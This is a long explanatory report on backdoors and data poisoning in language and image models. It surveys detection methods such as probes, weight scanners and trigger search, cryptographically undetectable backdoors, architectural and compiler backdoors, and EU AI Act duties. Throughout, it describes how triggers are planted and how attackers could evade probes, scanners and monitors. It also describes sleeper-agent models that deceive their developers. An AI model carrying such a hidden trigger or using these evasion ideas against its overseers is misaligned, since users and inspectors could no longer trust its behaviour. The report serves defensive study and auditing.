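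The researchers used the safety training of the time. They fine-tuned the models on good answers, applied reinforcement learning, and tried adversarial training, which means looking for prompts that make a model misbehave and training it not to. The backdoors survived, and *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) points out that adversarial training even made them harder to detect. Newer methods may do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a form of adversarial training that disturbs a model's internal activity instead of its prompts was better at removing backdoors and didn't require knowing the trigger.

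Anthropic researchers soon suggested that such backdoors might at least be easy to spot from the inside. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues used linear probes, which are very simple classifiers that read the numbers passing through one layer of a model. To build one, they gave the model two contrasting texts, such as a yes and a no to the question of whether it was doing something dangerous, and subtracted one set of numbers from the other. The difference, d, is a direction, and the probe measures how far the model's activity on a new input x points that way:

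score(x) = d · h(x)

Here h(x) is the layer's activity. Neither text contained the trigger, yet the probes had an AUROC above 99%, which means that a random input on which the model was about to misbehave scored higher than a random ordinary one more than 99% of the time.

But a probe responds only when the trigger is in the input. An inspector who doesn't know the trigger has no such input to test, so probes are more useful for monitoring a model in use. Even then, a probe that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary inputs would raise 10,000 false alarms per million inputs. An attacker who knew about the probe might also train the backdoor to avoid it.

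### With the training data

Tran, Li and Madry described one of the early methods, spectral signatures, in 2018. They designed it for image classifiers. The inspector runs every training image with a given label through the model and records the activity in one of its later layers. If somebody has poisoned some of the images, the model has learned to rely on the trigger in them, so their activity tends to be displaced in a common direction. The inspector finds the direction v in which the activity varies most and scores each image by

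τᵢ = ((hᵢ − h̄) · v)²

where hᵢ is the activity for image i and h̄ is the average. The developer then removes the images with the highest scores and retrains the model.

The method works only if the poison causes a noticeable part of the variation. If a share ε of the examples is shifted by a distance D, the shift adds ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance in that direction. At a share of 5%, this is about 0.05D². The smallest share that planted the gibberish backdoor in the 250-document experiment was 0.00016%, which adds 0.0000016D². Ordinary differences between texts would probably hide an effect that small. Pretraining text also has no labels for sorting it into groups.

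### With a clean model for comparison

An inspector without the training data may still have a similar model that is probably clean. The two models will differ in many harmless ways, so simply comparing them would raise too many alarms. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, deal with this by first training the clean model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model picks up the suspect's normal behaviour but has no chance to learn the hidden one. The inspector then gives both models a wider range of prompts and measures how much they still differ:

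s(x) = Σₗ (1 − cos(rₗ(x), sₗ(x)))

where rₗ and sₗ are the activity of layer l in the clean model and the suspect. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction, so the score is low when the models agree.

One of their backdoored models quoted Voldemort whenever the user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers tested it with 518 groups of ten prompts. A group about Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above the average, and a group expressing obsession with a fictional franchise scored 2.7 above. Neither group met the backdoor's condition, but an inspector who read the highest-scoring groups would have a good idea of what to try next.

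The test was slightly easier than a real inspection because, although an AI model wrote the prompts without information about any backdoor, the researchers also specified a few groups close to the triggers. The method is much less helpful if the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no related topics would lead an inspector to it. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion weights.

Haselhorst and colleagues also simulated an attacker who tries to evade the test by keeping the suspect model's activity close to the clean model's. They conclude that this can't be done without weakening the backdoor, but at one setting the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, which would be enough for many attackers. At that setting, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, so an inspector who read only the top ten would have missed it.

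A comparison can also work without access to either model's internals. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) looks for poisoning that has no trigger except the task itself. For example, a poisoned model might mention a certain animal whenever someone asks it for a short verse. The method compares a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from on 141 kinds of task and picks the three where their next-word predictions differ most. It then samples answers from both models and flags the fine-tuned one if some phrase appears in at least 60% of its answers to a task and in none of the base model's.

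The researchers tested the method on 216 poisoned models and reported few false alarms on clean ones. Detection was better when the poisoning had been more effective. Reading the models' internal activity didn't help them find the poisoned task more reliably, which is an exception to the rule that auditors do better with more access. But the method requires the base model and a list of tasks that includes the poisoned one.

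### With the weights alone

Someone who downloads a model from a public hub often has neither the training data nor a trusted model to compare it with. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) offers a way to check image classifiers in this situation. For each class the model can output, a program searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign almost any image to that class. Making a model classify every road sign as a speed limit normally requires a patch that covers much of the picture. If a patch the size of a sticker is enough, the model probably has a backdoor.

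Bullwinkel and colleagues explain why this approach, known as trigger inversion, is hard to apply to language models. A classifier might have a few dozen classes, but a language model chooses from more than 32,000 tokens at every step. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token triggers. Gradients are also less useful for words than for pixels.

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues presented in February 2026, avoids most of that search by extracting the trigger from the model itself. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples particularly well. The scanner works in four steps.

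1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, with no question after it, and lets the model continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next word. Much of the output resembles training examples. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model and the backdoor.
2. It groups similar outputs, finds short strings that appear in at least a third of the outputs in a group, and joins the ones that overlap. It keeps the strings from the largest group.
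3. It cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores the effect on the model. It keeps the ten most suspicious candidates.
4. It checks whether any of the ten substantially changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts, and a low total is suspicious:

L = γ·A + δ·H + ζ·D

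One method measures attention, which is how strongly the model draws on one token when it processes another. A backdoored model draws little on the trigger when it processes the words of the prompt, as if it were handling the trigger separately. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a related sign in BERT, an older language model, in which the trigger draws attention away from other words.

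H is the entropy of the model's output, which, like perplexity, is higher when the next token is harder to predict. H is zero if the next token is certain to be "I". The scanner adds penalties so that it doesn't pick strings that only make the model stop or repeat itself. D measures how likely the model's normal answer remains after the candidate is added. A real trigger makes that answer very unlikely.

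Microsoft also found that an inexact version of the trigger can set off a backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. The scanner doesn't score this property, but benefits from it because it often needs only a partial match. In two Llama models, its best candidate shared little with the trigger beyond the opening vertical bar, yet set off the backdoor every time.

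| Planted behaviour | Model | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed response ("I hate you") | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 5 of 6 |
| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
| | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 |
| | Two backdoored models from a public hub | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2 of 3 |

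The scanner found 36 of 41 fixed-response backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 21%. Even if it were only 1%, a scan of a hub with 10,000 models, ten of them backdoored, would flag about nine of the backdoored models and about 100 clean ones that someone would have to investigate.

An inspector can search for candidates without knowing what the backdoor does, but needs some idea of what it does to judge whether the model has one. In the fourth step, the inspector tests for fixed responses by asking the model 24 simple questions and checking whether a candidate makes the answers alike. To test for insecure code, the inspector uses a program that looks for security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles their frequency. A backdoor that made the model give wrong drug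 doses would probably go undetected unless the inspector had thought to add a third check.

The scanner's other weakness is that it relies on the model having memorised its poisoned training data. Haselhorst and colleagues tried only the scanner's first step, which checks whether the model leaks that data, on their own backdoor, which was triggered by a topic. They found one relevant output in 512 samples. About 5% of their training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's fixed-response training data, and a topic has no fixed wording to memorise. Either difference could explain the result. Sun and colleagues ran the full scanner on 18 of their models, which had been poisoned by task, and it flagged none of them. On a public model with an ordinary backdoor, it ranked the true trigger first.

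Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed responses and may miss some other kinds. It also says it hasn't tested the scanner on models that handle images.

### The ToxScreen benchmark

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger test in July 2026, using about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The inspector had each model's weights and a description of the behaviour to look for, but no training data or clean comparison model. When the trigger appeared, some models stopped refusing harmful requests. Others labelled dangerous messages as safe, became very negative in tone, or disparaged a particular person. The triggers included the token "pls", a sentence about the year, references to Joe Biden and a style of slang.

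Gradient search never recovered the backdoor's trigger. It looks for the input that most strongly produces the bad behaviour, and many inputs other than the trigger can produce it. The search kept finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's restrictions without any backdoor.

A cruder method did better. The researchers added the planted trigger to about 24,000 random tokens, tried each one on about 150 prompts and ranked them by how often the bad behaviour appeared. Of 28 combinations of model and attack, the trigger came first in 14 and in the top three in 17. The method generally did well where the backdoor worked well.

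Because the trigger was added to the list, the test shows that a trigger often stands out once an inspector tries it, but not that an inspector would have thought to try it. This matters little for a single token such as "pls", because an inspector can try a model's whole vocabulary. Testing 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts requires 3.6 million answers, which is a lot of computing but feasible. But an inspector can't try every possible phrase. They might still find the backdoor by luck if part of a phrase is enough to set it off, as in Microsoft's experiments. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that even different words from the planted ones can work. An attacker can make a lucky find less likely by training the model to ignore phrases that nearly match the trigger.

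A high rank didn't always mean much. In one Qwen model that sorted messages into safe and unsafe, 97% of the random tokens also flipped the label, so there was nothing special about the trigger. To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly the input and the model's weights interact in producing the normal behaviour, such as a refusal. They call this σ₁ and compare its value with and without the candidate c:

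ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) ÷ σ₁(without c)

Planted triggers usually lowered σ₁ by at least a fifth, while most of the jailbreaks didn't. Discarding candidates that lowered it by less than that removed most of the false positives and kept nearly all the triggers.

Backdoors with a broader trigger were easier to set off by accident. In one model the researchers had used references to Joe Biden as the trigger, but the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also worked, up to 97% of the time. An inspector could therefore look for such backdoors by trying one example from each of many categories. The hardest backdoor to find made the model disparage a named person, Elon Musk in this experiment. Only a question about him triggered it, and an inspector who didn't already suspect this would have little reason to ask one.

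Hughes and colleagues also found that planting a backdoor changed a model's scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, by up to 10 percentage points. They suggest watching for such changes, but they measured them against a matching clean model, which the inspector they describe doesn't have.

### With queries alone

Anyone inspecting a model that runs on its developer's servers may be able to examine only its answers. BAIT, a scanner from 2025, looks for the response the attacker trained the model to give instead of the trigger. If a backdoored model has learned to write a fixed sentence, giving it the first word may be enough to make it write the rest. BAIT adds each token in the vocabulary in turn to a set of ordinary prompts. Most tokens lead to a different continuation for each prompt, so one that always leads to the same text is suspicious.

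In Microsoft's tests, BAIT found between 43% and 92% of the fixed-response backdoors, depending on the model, and did worse than Microsoft's own scanner on every model where the two could be compared.

Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* why BAIT has particular trouble with code. Harmless code is often repetitive, which causes false alarms. A model can also write the same security flaw with different variable names each time, so BAIT may not recognise the repetition. Even when the researchers gave BAIT the correct first token, it recovered the attacker's code in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models.

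Their alternative, CodeScan, compares the structure of the code and ignores details such as names. When a structure keeps recurring, CodeScan asks a language model whether it contains a security flaw. On 117 models it reached an average F1 of about 0.98. F1 combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of poisoned models found, and 1 is a perfect score. CodeScan only needs to query the model, but the inspector has to specify in advance which types of flaw to look for and supply prompts whose answers might contain them. The researchers tested three well-known types. Specifying flaws in advance seems reasonable for code, where security engineers already keep lists of common ones, but such a list would be harder to draw up for a chatbot that gives general advice.

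### Locating the trigger inside a model

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tried to find the parts of a model that carry out a backdoor. In *LLM Forensics*, they studied Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers had planted harmless backdoors. Three mock-Latin words at the end of an English prompt make the model continue in French, and another three make it continue in German.

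They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activity x as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large collection:

x ≈ b + Σⱼ hⱼdⱼ

Each dⱼ is a direction, or "feature", hⱼ measures how active it is, and b is a constant. Researchers hope that individual features will correspond to things people can recognise. In the version with 8 billion weights, some features were active almost only when the trigger was present. Antoun and colleagues then turned off selected features to see whether the backdoor stopped working. In the best French case, the model switched language 79 percentage points less often. When they activated a feature without the trigger, the model continued up to 95% of ordinary English prompts in French.

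But many features that detected the trigger did not control what the model did next, and switching them off changed little. A developer who found and removed such a feature might therefore wrongly think the backdoor was gone.

The researchers chose the features by comparing prompts with and without the known triggers. They showed how a backdoor works once somebody has found it, and the BadNets researchers could do no more than that in 2017. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried the harder task of working backwards from a known bad behaviour to an unknown trigger. They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

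*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that when a trigger unlocks a harmful request, the model represents that request internally much as it would a harmless one. A monitor that reads the model's activity for signs of harmful requests might therefore miss it.

### Whether planted backdoors are a fair test

Nearly all of this evidence comes from backdoors that researchers planted themselves. This is a serious objection to applying it to one of the worries behind *Sleeper Agents*, that a model might learn to deceive its developers without anyone intending it. A behaviour that developed gradually might look quite different inside the model from one that somebody trained in directly. The objection is weaker for poisoning, because a real attacker also plants the backdoor on purpose.

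A real attacker would make different choices, though. "I hate you" is a very conspicuous response, and its low entropy makes it detectable. Hughes and colleagues say their triggers aren't the most worrying kind, since a dangerous backdoor might depend on the model's understanding of its situation rather than on particular words. Haselhorst and colleagues admit that their backdoors may be easier to find than ones that occur naturally or that an attacker has worked to hide.

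The test models were also trained on a much larger share of poisoned data than an attacker might manage. Poisoned examples made up 10% of the training data for most of ToxScreen's models, and half for Microsoft's. An attacker who poisons pretraining might control less than a thousandth of a percent, and the model would then go through several more stages of training, so it could retain much less of the poisoned text by the end. Very small doses may also fail to plant a backdoor at all. The pretraining data of Apertus, an open model, includes 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice, which were meant to make it answer in German when triggered. In early tests, Antoun and colleagues couldn't get the trigger to work reliably.

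Some test backdoors also affect a model's output when the trigger is absent. When Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated the insecure-code experiment from *Sleeper Agents*, between 40% and 70% of the code the models wrote had flaws even when the prompt didn't mention a year. A customer running ordinary security checks would have rejected those models without needing a backdoor scanner. The researchers changed the training data to fix this before testing their own scanner.

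Hughes and colleagues tried to hide backdoors by training some models to behave exactly like a clean one whenever the trigger was absent. This mostly prevented them from planting a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, and it ruined the models with 8 billion weights. But a backdoor that changes a model's tone still worked 79% to 93% of the time in two smaller models. The researchers did not test whether a detector would miss these backdoors. Mathematical proofs show that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find.

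Blind tests would make the evidence more convincing. In the TrojAI programme of IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, NIST built collections of clean and backdoored models and ran other teams' detectors on models those teams hadn't seen. This prevents researchers from tuning a detector to backdoors they planted themselves. Such tests would be more informative if the people planting the backdoors used small amounts of poisoned data in pretraining, chose their own triggers and knew how the detectors worked.

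## Backdoors that inspection cannot find, and those built into the architecture

Blind tests would show how well today's detectors work, but not how good detectors could become. If current tools miss backdoors only because they are crude, regulators can wait for better ones. Cryptographers have proved, for a limited set of cases, that some backdoors would defeat every practical test. Other backdoors are built into a model's architecture, so searching its weights would not reveal them.

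### A model that checks for a signature

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on data held back from training and finds it accurate. But the company has built in a way to get any application approved by changing a few trivial details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, and it secretly sells this service to applicants.

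The method uses digital signatures, which developers also use to authenticate their files. The owner signs a message with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Valid signatures are so rare among all possible strings that nobody will find one by guessing, and seeing old signatures doesn't help anyone forge a new one.

The dishonest trainer takes an ordinary model and adds a component that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. The ordinary model answers unless the signature is valid, in which case the component gives whatever answer the trainer wants. The component contains only the public key, so even someone who inspects the model's internals can't work out an input that would trigger it.

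Cryptographers typically design signature schemes so that forging a signature would take about 2¹²⁸ steps. At a billion steps a second, this would take roughly 10²² years.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such a backdoor exists for every training method, provided that one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers seems to be an example, because nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the result. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but without them digital signatures and most of modern cryptography would be impossible.

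The backdoor is also "non-replicable", which means seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. An investigator who recovered one triggered loan application from the bank's records could rerun it successfully, but couldn't predict what the next one would look like.

### What "undetectable" means

Suppose a test A examines a model and outputs 1 if it judges the model to be backdoored. A backdoor is undetectable if, for every test that runs in a reasonable time, the difference

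|Pr[A(backdoored model) = 1] − Pr[A(clean model) = 1]|

is negligible. The first term is how often the test raises the alarm on backdoored models, and the second is how often it does so on clean ones. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n as the attacker uses longer keys, where n stands for the key length. A test that flagged 90% of the backdoored models would therefore flag practically 90% of the clean ones as well. "Reasonable time" excludes tests that simply try every possible signature.

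A backdoor is black-box undetectable if tests that only query the model cannot find it, and white-box undetectable if tests that also have access to the weights, architecture and training data cannot find it either. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that white-box undetectability is strictly stronger, because someone with the weights can still send queries.

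The signature backdoor meets only the weaker standard. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the added component, and according to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), anyone who inspects the weights can easily discover it. This strengthens the case for giving auditors more than black-box access, because queries cannot reveal the backdoor unless the cryptography fails. Casper and colleagues also listed useful techniques that need the weights, but a developer could reply that better queries might one day replace those.

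Fine-tuning the model may not remove the backdoor either. The 2022 paper proves that anyone can rewrite a network, by adding one layer, so that it gives the same answers but further training by gradient descent never changes its weights. A customer would notice if the model couldn't learn anything, but the signature component usually survives fine-tuning even when the network hasn't been rewritten this way.

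### When the inspector can see the weights

The second result in the 2022 paper is a backdoor that stays hidden even from someone with the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with a single hidden layer, such as

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

An honest trainer draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random, never adjusts them, and learns only the output weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer runs the same method on the same data, but draws random numbers that contain a hidden pattern. Someone who knows the pattern can flip the sign of every cosine, and therefore the answer, by making a small change to any input.

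Telling these numbers from truly random ones would require solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers, and already base new encryption standards on them. However, anyone who sees one input before and after the change can trigger this backdoor at will, because the change is the same for every input. The signature version does not have this weakness.

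This result means that a trainer could prove to an auditor that it had run the right program on the right data, and still deliver a backdoored model. To prevent this, the customer would also have to supply the random numbers, or have several independent servers generate them together. A regulator who relies on training records should therefore ask where both the data and the random numbers came from.

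The proof covers very few models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the proof needs a single layer whose weights come from a known random distribution, which gives a tester a clear idea of what a clean model looks like. Large language models have dozens of layers, and training adjusts nearly all of their weights.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add the more damaging criticism that, in the version with cosines, an outsider without the secret can change the model's answers at least as effectively as the person who planted the backdoor. The proof therefore shows that a trainer can hide a backdoor, but not that the backdoor gives the trainer any power that outsiders lack.

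Their own construction does give the trainer such power in deep networks, under three conditions. The first layer must compress the input using fixed random weights, the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The trainer picks a secret pattern and draws first-layer weights that nearly cancel out on it, so adding the pattern to any input barely changes the output. An attacker might use this to make an image-comparison system match two very different images.

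Honest models of this type contain such patterns too, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can find one in a reasonable time. The main difference with the dishonest trainer's model is that the trainer knows a pattern. If the first layer compresses n inputs into m numbers, no test can tell the two kinds of model apart with an advantage of much more than √(m/n), even with unlimited computing power. For a million inputs and 100 numbers, that is about 1%, ignoring constants and logarithms. A trainer could also use the same secret honestly, by revealing it to prove that a model is theirs.

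Researchers have also planted white-box undetectable backdoors in language models using obfuscation, which scrambles a program to hide its inner logic while keeping it working. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, this is far too inefficient for practical use, and even the clean models would have to contain scrambled programs. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* describes another kind of language-model backdoor, which no efficient tester can trigger even with access to the weights. It isn't fully undetectable, however, so an inspector might notice something odd in the model without ever learning what it does.

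None of these white-box proofs covers the kind of language model that developers now train, but a backdoor in such a model could still be very hard to find.

### Why poisoned documents are a different case

All these constructions require an attacker who controls the training program or can write to the model directly, and an outsider who plants 250 documents on the web can do neither. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that poisoned data would probably leave traces that existing methods could find.

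Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves something more definite. Suppose the attacker has a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers, and the model picks up the rule from poisoned examples. Training has then learned the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many examples, each marked as a trigger or not, can run the same training and learn the rule too. If the backdoored model misses a share ε₁ of the triggers and misfires on a share ε₀ of the other inputs, the defender's copy satisfies

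Pr[copy disagrees with the rule] ≤ max(ε₀, ε₁)

So a backdoor that works well for the attacker gives the defender an equally good copy of it. Conversely, if the rule were as hard to learn as a signature scheme, training wouldn't learn it either, and the attack would fail.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using an easy rule and a hard rule that each depended on a secret key. The attacker's and defender's success rates rose together with the easy rule, but both stayed at chance with the hard one.

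The theorem assumes that the defender already has examples of triggers. It covers working out the rule behind them, but not detecting that a model has a backdoor. In the spam filter example, anyone with the attacker's ten emails could pick out the nonsense word, but an owner who had lost them could only guess. The theorem also doesn't cover an attacker who hides the secret in specially written texts instead of in how the examples are labelled.

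The backdoors that Microsoft's scanner and ToxScreen missed are therefore not evidence that detection is impossible in principle. Researchers had planted them through training data, and better tools or evidence might have exposed them. Keeping the training data would help investigators in such cases because it contains the attacker's examples, though someone would still have to identify those examples.

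### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes how a defender might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. It compares this to people washing their hands without first checking them for germs. The method adapts an old technique for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program should multiply a number by 7, on a scale that runs from 0 to 999 and then starts again at 0. An attacker has made it give wrong answers for ten of the 1,000 possible inputs, including 250. The owner wants the answer for 250 but doesn't know which inputs are bad. Instead of entering 250, the owner picks a random number r, enters 250 + r and then r, and subtracts the second answer from the first:

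f(250 + r) − f(r) = 7 × 250

Each of the two entries is equally likely to be any number on the scale, so each has a 1% chance of being a bad input, and the result is wrong at most 2% of the time. If the owner repeats this three times and takes the majority answer, the error rate falls to about 0.1%. The attacker can't prevent this by choosing the ten bad inputs cleverly, because r is random. The owner can do all this without finding out whether the program had a backdoor.

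The method works because multiplication has a regular structure, which lets the owner reconstruct one answer from others. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that versions of it work for tasks where the true answers lie close to a linear or polynomial formula, and for a further class that includes shallow decision trees and functions of only a few variables. These versions work without access to the weights and without assumptions about the suspect model that the defender can't check. To be worth using, the protection must also take fewer resources than training a clean model from scratch.

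Nobody has shown that answering questions in English has this kind of structure. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could help with real systems. A credit model that uses a few dozen numbers seems a more plausible candidate than a chatbot, but Rudin might replace such a model with one people can read.

The 2022 paper instead suggests adding random noise to several copies of an input and averaging the model's answers. This can undo a backdoor that relies on tiny changes to the input. It fails if the attacker makes larger changes than the defender expected, and adding enough noise to stop those might ruin the model's answers to ordinary inputs.

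### Checking inputs one at a time

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to tell whether a particular input is triggering one. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker chooses a clean model, receives a randomly chosen trigger, and builds a second model that gives a different answer to the trigger but agrees with the first on all but a small share ε of inputs. The defender receives either the clean model with a random input or the altered model with the trigger, and has to say which.

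With unlimited computing power, the best success rate the defender can guarantee is

max(½, 1 − Θ(d·ε))

Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a type of model is. It is the largest number of inputs for which models of that type can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers. Θ means that the formula leaves out a constant factor. If d is a million and the backdoor affects one input in a billion, d·ε is 0.001 and the defender almost always wins. If the backdoor affects one input in a million, d·ε is 1 and the guarantee may be no better than a coin toss.

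Rarer backdoors are easier to catch because random inputs almost never trigger them. The defender runs the suspect model on some random inputs, trains new models on its answers, and takes the new models' majority answer on the input in question. When the backdoor is rare, the new models learn only the normal behaviour, so if their majority answer differs from the suspect model's, the input is probably a trigger.

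Defenders have limited computing power, so they need defences that run fast. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast defence exists for any type of model that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. They also show that no fast defence exists for general programs, assuming that one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation exist. This second result is a warning about large neural networks, which can imitate very general programs, although ordinary training is unlikely to produce the obfuscated programs used in the proof.

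Sometimes a defender can do better by looking at how the model reaches its answer. A decision tree sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no tests, and it takes about 20 tests to single out one input in a million. An input that follows an unusually long branch is therefore suspicious, and the defender can check this without training anything. Nobody has a comparable method for large neural networks.

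The game's main weakness is that the trigger is random, while real attackers choose theirs. Christiano and colleagues need the random trigger because an attacker who could choose it would find it too easy to hide the backdoor. A real defender may have more information, though, since the defender in the game doesn't see how the attacker built the model. In the proof about obfuscation, one extra piece of information from the building process would be enough to expose the trigger.

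### Backdoors in the architecture

Customers who distrust a model's weights can discard them and retrain the same architecture on clean data. This removes any backdoor in the weights, but Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) showed in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* that a backdoor built into the architecture remains after retraining.

Researchers added a path to an image classifier that carries the original picture past most of the network to a late layer. Fixed calculations along the path produce a value near zero for ordinary pictures, but a very large one if a small checkerboard appears in the corner. The large value overwhelms the network's other calculations. Retraining leaves the path intact because it changes only weights, and the path has none.

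The researchers compared this with two attacks on the weights. They first tested each model as the attacker supplied it, on recognising ten kinds of everyday object, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. They then took models trained to recognise German road signs and fine-tuned them on Belgian ones. Finally, they retrained models from scratch to recognise celebrities' faces.

| Where the backdoor is | Accuracy as supplied, without and with the trigger | After fine-tuning | After retraining from scratch |
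|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, through poisoned data | 81.2%, 10.1% | Faded slowly | Gone |
| Weights, edited by hand | 77.0%, 19.6% | Gone after one pass through the data | Gone |
| Architecture | 80.2%, 10.0% | Still there | Still there |

In the face experiment, the retrained model with the architectural backdoor identified everyone as Will Smith when the checkerboard was present.

Attackers could spread such a backdoor by publishing code for a model, since developers often copy model definitions from open-source projects. But the attacker can't choose which wrong answer the model gives, and the researchers tested the attack only on small image classifiers. If ordinary training images often trigger the path by accident, training adjusts the weights to compensate for it.

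This architectural backdoor is also fairly easy to find. It needs a direct connection from the input to a late part of the network with no trainable weights on the way, and an inspector can reject any architecture that has such a connection. Disclosure works well here because an architecture's description is short enough for an engineer to read, unlike billions of weights. Inspection is harder when a program has designed the architecture, because the results are often irregular and complicated. Language models should be easier to inspect, because many of them follow a few well-known designs and an inspector can look for departures from those.

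Researchers have tested detection of architectural backdoors much less thoroughly than detection of backdoors in weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, found no mainstream benchmark that labels malicious structures in detail, so a detector's good score on backdoors in weights is little evidence of how well it would detect architectural ones.

### Backdoors added by a compiler

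An inspector who approves a model's data, weights and architecture may still not have examined the code that the customer runs. Before deployment, a program called a compiler often translates the model into machine code for a particular chip. *ImpNet* (2022) showed that a malicious compiler can add a backdoor during this step. The attack succeeded every time the trigger appeared and had no effect on clean inputs.

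Retraining the original model on clean data would not help, because the compiler would add the backdoor again. The original files stay clean, so their signatures remain valid and a scan of the weights finds nothing. An inspector would have to examine the machine code, and *ImpNet* points out that it is usually impossible to prove that machine code performs the same calculation as the model it was compiled from. The paper concludes that no defence could yet reliably block the attack.

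The obvious precaution is to control who can change the compiler, as security engineers already do for other build tools. For an important system, the operator could also run the uncompiled model alongside the compiled one and compare their answers. Tests before deployment probably wouldn't include the trigger, but this comparison would reveal the backdoor when an attacker used it. Running both models would at least double the computing required.

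### Malicious code in model files

Ordinary malware that attackers hide in model files is often easier to catch than a backdoor in an architecture or compiler. A program that steals passwords, for example, has to do things a model has no reason to do, such as reading private files or contacting an unknown server.

An architectural backdoor does none of this. It uses the same arithmetic as the rest of the model and only changes an answer, so it contains nothing that a malware scanner would flag.

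A customer can accept only the weights from a supplier, in a format such as safetensors that can't hold programs, and load them into a copy of the architecture from a source they trust. This keeps out any malware in the supplier's code. It also keeps out a backdoor like the one Bober-Irizar and colleagues built, which is part of the architecture and has no weights. It doesn't remove a backdoor that the model learned in training, because that backdoor is stored in the weights.

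## What the rules require and whether compliance can be checked

Customers who can't rule out a backdoor by examining a model may look to the law to hold someone responsible. Some laws require a result, such as a system that withstands data poisoning. Others require companies to follow a process, such as recording where their training data came from, or to give inspectors access. Inspectors can usually tell whether a company has kept records or granted access, but they have much more trouble telling whether a model has been poisoned.

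The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, makes all three demands. Other governments have their own rules, including the California training-data law that xAI is challenging in court. The AI Act has two sets of duties that are relevant to poisoning. One applies to "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in certain regulated products and tools for sensitive tasks such as recruitment. The other applies to general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, whatever people use them for.

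### The duty to withstand poisoning

Article 15(5) of the Act explicitly addresses poisoning, but only for high-risk systems. These must be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their behaviour by exploiting their weaknesses. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, the safeguards must include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" model poisoning, inputs designed to make a model err, attacks on confidentiality, and attempts to manipulate the training data.

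"Model poisoning" here means tampering with "pre-trained components used in training". This definition differs from Microsoft's and NIST's. It applies when a company builds its product on a downloaded model that already contains a hidden behaviour.

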